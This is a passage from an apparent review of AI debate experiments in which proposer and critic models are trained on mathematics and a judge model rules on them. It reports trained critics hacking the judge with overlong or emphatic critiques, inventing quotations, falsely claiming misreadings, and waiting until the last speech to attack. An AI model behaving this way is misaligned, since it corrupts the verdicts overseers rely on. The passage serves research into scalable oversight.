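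A zero-sum reward can therefore remove a free critic's honest agreement even if the critic is prompted to give it. Rewarding the critic for agreeing correctly might preserve it. Kenton and colleagues tried debates that allowed draws in preliminary experiments, but these did no better than training without a critic.

The trained critic sometimes pointed out real gaps in a solution, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. In early experiments with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions.

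Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic or the judge was limiting the debates' performance. When they rewarded the critic for labelling solutions correctly, it learned to do so, but when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct label, it improved only slowly. A strong critic can therefore identify the right verdict and still fail to persuade the judge. This is consistent with Elasky and colleagues' idea that the critic's knowledge is not enough unless the judge responds well to it.

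#### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, a critique protected the proposer's accuracy less well, but adding a rebuttal restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the ordinary judge and a critique alone. Preliminary experiments with the ordinary judge had found no benefit from a rebuttal.

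Even with a rebuttal, the critic facing the weakened judge often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer answered in bold text and capital letters. But the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal. Letting the proposer answer false objections can apparently help even when neither player argues well.

In another test, the prompt told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as before, both with and without a critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because a harmful goal acquired through training might be harder to remove than an instruction in a prompt.

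#### Training against an open-weight judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment that also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its weaker judge was the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer became more accurate, and its final accuracy was between that of a proposer trained without a critic and that of one trained on known answers. But the judge's verdicts became much less accurate because it rejected more and more correct answers.

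The critic caused this by learning to condemn every solution in emphatic language. In longer debates, it would first agree with the proposer and then attack in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. An open-weight judge can therefore become worse at labelling answers while the answers improve. This can happen if correct solutions still score slightly higher than wrong ones after the attack, because training and selection both depend on relative scores.

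The curves came from one training run per method, so chance may account for some of the differences. Each speech was also limited to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was necessary because the debaters could already solve most of the problems. In their own experiment, the proposer had more room to improve without an artificial limit.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou also used reinforcement learning, training models on long-context reasoning tasks to play the prover-estimator game described earlier. They describe misaligned incentives even though the rewards were designed to match the theory. The second player in this game estimates probabilities instead of attacking an answer, so the failure does not directly apply to a proposer and critic.

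### Differences that cannot be separated

The open-weight judges in the 2024 Google DeepMind study and the NeurIPS study were also the smallest, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their poor results could reflect their size, their age or how their developers trained them. Making a model's weights public cannot itself affect its verdicts. None of these studies compares equally capable open and closed judges.

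The effect of assigning sides is also hard to separate from the effect of the task. In the studies with assigned sides, the judge chose between two short answers instead of ruling on a whole program, a grid or a mathematical solution, so either change could explain a difference in judge accuracy. The effect of hiding a text is somewhat easier to isolate because the 2024 study assigned sides both with and without a hidden article, although it used different questions in the two conditions.

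The two mathematics training experiments of 2026 used different debaters, judges, problems and limits on length. The judge remained more reliable in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, which had the stronger judge and strict word limits on critiques. Giving Llama 3.1 8B the same word-limited critiques would show how much of the difference came from the judge.
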